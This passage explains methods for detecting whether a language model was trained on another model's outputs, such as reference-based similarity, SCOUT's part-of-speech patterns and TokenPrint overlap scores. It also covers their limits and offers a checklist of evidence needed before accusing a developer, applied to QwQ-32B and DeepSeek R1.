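Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, retested the method on 12 public models that other groups had made by further training R1's students. The method identified R1 in all 12 on mathematics problems, but in none on one set of everyday conversation prompts and in four on another. The results also depended on the reference model. When the reference was a version that had already learned from R1, the method identified R1 in only three of the 12 on mathematics, because the change it detects had happened before that version was made.

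The SCOUT method doesn't need a reference model. It replaces every word with its part of speech, so that "let me try" becomes "verb, pronoun, verb", and compares how often the student and each candidate teacher use such sequences. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 models on all four sets of prompts. An investigator can therefore identify a teacher from sentence patterns without considering the specific words, and these patterns can persist through later reinforcement learning.

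SCOUT has trouble distinguishing a teacher model from other models trained on it. In a test on seven models trained on R1, SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all seven when given the original ten candidates. When the researchers added other models trained on R1 to the list, SCOUT identified R1 for only one of the seven, while the reference-based method still identified it for six. An investigator who leaves the teacher's relatives off the list may therefore get a confident answer even though one of those relatives would have matched equally well.

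Training on a second teacher can also hide the first. In 36 test cases, Jang and colleagues took a student that had learned from one teacher and trained it further on 800 answers from another. A quarter of the way through this second round, SCOUT identified the new teacher in every case. In a similar experiment with 18 cases, they finished the second round and then removed the new teacher from the list of candidates. SCOUT identified the original teacher in six cases, the number expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates. A negative result therefore can't rule out that a developer trained its model on a particular teacher if it has trained the model again since.

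### Models that look related but aren't

Two models can also become very similar without either learning from the other. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 open models 250 unfinished prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and recorded the 20 most likely next tokens according to a layer near the end of each model. For every pair of models, they divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. A score of 1 means the lists are identical, and 0 means they have no tokens in common.

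| Relationship between the two models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical text | 0.48 |
| One is a fine-tuned version of the other | 0.39 |
| Same developer, successive generations | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 |

The models in the first row are three sizes of Pythia. None started from another's weights or was trained on another's answers, but they scored higher than models that were parent and child. Each of the top two rows covers only three pairs, and some of the gap between them comes from shared token vocabularies. Correcting for that brought the scores to 0.35 and 0.33, too close to tell the two relationships apart.

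The Pythia models also share a developer and a training recipe. But Cerebras-GPT, which a different company trained on the same text with a different token vocabulary, still resembled Pythia much more than unrelated models did. OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's OPT were trained separately on overlapping web text, and their similarity score was 0.40, about the same as for a model and its fine-tuned version.

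Wu and colleagues argue that if two different training histories can produce the same outputs, any score calculated from those outputs will be the same for both histories, so no such score can show which one is real. The investigator needs other information, such as dates, earlier versions or the models' weights.

A smaller test in the same paper shows how this could lead to a false accusation. Wu and colleagues compared the first token of 13 models' answers with that of DeepSeek-V3, which they treat as the teacher of the models trained on R1. A Llama model trained on R1 agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for a Llama model without that training. InternLM, a Chinese model not known to have been trained on R1, agreed on 85%. Someone who ranked the models by resemblance would have suspected InternLM before the Llama model that was trained on R1, so the difference between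 the two Llama models is the better clue.

These prompts mostly test facts and code, so the scores don't measure how often separately trained models share a word like "delve". They still show that a high similarity score needs to be compared with scores for models that were trained on the same text but have no teacher model in common.

### Checks an accusation should pass

Before accusing a developer of training on another company's model, an investigator should be able to show the following.

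1. **The answers come from the accused model.** The investigator should run the published weights where possible instead of relying on a hosted service.
2. **The evidence was not picked to fit.** The words or the scoring method should be fixed in advance and should give the same result on a fresh set of prompts.
3. **The model changed at the right time.** It should have become more like the suspected teacher than its previous version was, and only after the teacher's answers were available.
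4. **Unrelated models don't show the same resemblance.** The comparison should include models of the same age, students of other chatbots and close relatives of the suspected teacher.
5. **The method rarely accuses the innocent.** The investigator should report how often it flags models that did not learn from the teacher, and what it does when the true teacher is missing from the list.
6. **The evidence has not been counted twice.** Related words should count as one habit, or the total should be compared with the totals for unrelated models.
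7. **A common source is unlikely.** Published datasets, training records and known AI judges should not explain the resemblance equally well.
8. **Something other than style supports the claim.** Account records, payment details, internal documents or a planted watermark can provide evidence that a resemblance can't.

The evidence about QwQ-32B passes several of these checks, but not all. R1's answers also circulated in public datasets, and no outside record shows how Alibaba obtained any that it used. QwQ probably learned from text generated by R1, but the evidence doesn't support an accusation of theft, and R1's terms allow other developers to train on its answers.
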